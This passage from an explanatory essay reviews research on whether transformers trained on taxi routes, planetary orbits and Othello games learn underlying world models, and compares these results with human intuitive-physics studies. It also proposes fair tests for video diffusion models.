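For their main experiment, the researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They used three training sets: shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and random walks. A state was the taxi's current intersection and its destination. To test whether a network treated a state the same way regardless of the route taken to it, they took two routes to that state and looked for a continuation that the network allowed after one route but not the other. The "same state" score is the share of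 comparisons in which they found none. For two different states, they looked at continuations that are valid from one state but not the other. The "different states" score is the share of these continuations that the network also allowed from the first state but not the second.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Same state | Different states | Valid routes with 1% detours |
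|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 69% |
| Shortest, altered streets | Nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 52% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The last column shows the results when the researchers gave each turn a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a random legal one. Without these detours, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time.

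Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and found streets running in impossible directions or passing over other streets. A few errors could distort any reconstructed map, so they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map they reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

The same-state test is strict because one stray turn can make the network fail a comparison. The test counts a continuation as allowed if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. The random-walk network failed half of these comparisons but reached its destination 97 per cent of the time when half its turns were random detours. A network can therefore track the state well enough for a hard task without treating equivalent histories exactly alike.

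Vafa and colleagues expect the idea to extend beyond finite worlds. To test a video diffusion model, researchers could simulate a ball that arrives at the same point with the same speed and spin in two ways, once after rolling down a ramp and once after a push. They would give the model each opening and generate many rollouts. Video has no list of legal moves, so they would compare where the ball goes. Rollouts from the two histories should differ no more than two batches of rollouts from the same history.

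For a model that accepts only one frame, a test could use two pictures of the same state with different wallpaper. FlipTest does the opposite, pairing different states that look almost alike. A model that tracks the state should pass both kinds of test.

### Kepler's orbits and Newton's forces

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's law of gravity also applied to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the more general law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights, again not a diffusion model, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

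The researchers then briefly trained the network on a new task and studied how it extended what it had learned. A network that represents masses, distances and velocities should easily learn other quantities that depend on them. They call this method an inductive bias probe, although it measures the network's behaviour after retraining instead of reading its activations.

One new task was to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

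F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. The researchers also retrained it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. In five different samples, they found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

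That comparison may be unfair. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up as having a fixed sun. If that's right, a planet's path doesn't depend on its own mass, so no network could work out the mass, or the full force, from the orbit. Acceleration would have been a better target, because it depends only on the sun's mass and the planet's distance from the sun. But the unknown mass doesn't explain why the predicted forces failed to fall with the square of the distance.

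Liu and colleagues found that the data's encoding was another cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly (R² of 0.86 for a linear probe), and without accurate positions it couldn't accurately calculate the distance between two bodies.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on exact coordinates, with noise added to the past positions. When a network was given 100 past positions, probes read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, probes read the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The network given 100 positions also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Better prediction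 was therefore not a sign that a network had learned Newton's version. Because these results come from linear probes, they show only that the forces were readable, and don't establish that the network would have passed the retraining test.

Vafa and colleagues also retrained networks on made-up functions of the board in Othello. Training on games had made the transformer more likely to treat different boards alike, and its score for telling them apart had fallen from 0.84 to 0.62. It tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, and knowing those moves is enough to predict one move.

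To adapt the method to video, researchers could invent a rule that links a ball's colour to its speed and retrain a diffusion model on a hundred clips that follow the rule. They would repeat this with many rules. If the model has learned to represent speed, new balls moving at the same speed should get the same colour, whatever their size or background. Training an untrained network on the same clips would show how much of the result came from the retraining.

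### Do people pass?

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked American students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew it continuing to curve, although the ball would go straight. Many also thought that an object dropped by a walking person falls straight down, when it keeps moving forward as it falls. By the standard sceptics apply to video models, these students had not learned the laws of motion.

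But people do much better in other settings, so they too show a gap between competence and performance. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* describes the errors as real but dependent on context, and most common when the display leaves out a lot of information. People prepare their muscles correctly to catch balls of different masses dropped from different heights, and they can infer the masses of colliding objects from the objects' motion.

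In 2013, Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people judge scenes by running approximate simulations in their heads. *Life and Understanding* explains that their "intuitive physics engine" treats each run as a statistical sample. To judge whether a stack of blocks will fall, it would run the physics several times from slightly uncertain starting positions and base its answer on the share of runs in which the stack falls.

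This can be applied to the cube at the edge of a desk. Let m be the distance of its centre of mass past the edge, and σ the typical error in a viewer's estimate of that distance. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of judging that the cube will fall is

P(fall) = Φ(m/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With m = 2.9 centimetres and σ = 3, a viewer is right 83 per cent of the time and gets both frames of a minimal pair right 69 per cent of the time. At half a centimetre from the edge, the pair score drops to 32 per cent, close to the 25 per cent for guessing. A viewer with perfect physics and imperfect eyesight therefore looks like a guesser near the boundary.

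Psychologists disagree about whether people predict physical events by simulating them. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* describes an older theory, in which people learn rules from experience and apply them to scenes that look similar. Someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall expects a half-supported plate to fall too. On that theory, people also rely partly on similar past cases. *When it all falls down* treats human predictions as probabilistic under either theory.

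Even if people do simulate, a machine might not have to. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn against confusing a mechanism that is sufficient for a task with one that is necessary.

A fair comparison needs measured human scores. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Human participants should see the same frames and wording as the model, with no extra views. Since they can't draw a video, they could choose an outcome or mark where an object will end up. Researchers should score their answers by pairs, as they do for the model.

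Some differences between people and models will remain. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people get tired and can't set aside what they already know, whereas a program has only the skills it was trained to develop. Researchers can limit tiredness by keeping sessions short. They can reduce the advantage of experience by using a simulated world with unfamiliar rules and giving people and models the same number of examples.

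They should also report accuracy at each distance from the boundary. If people score near 25 per cent on pairs a few millimetres apart, a model's failure there shows little. If a model fails where nearly everyone succeeds, it is missing something that people can get from the same picture.
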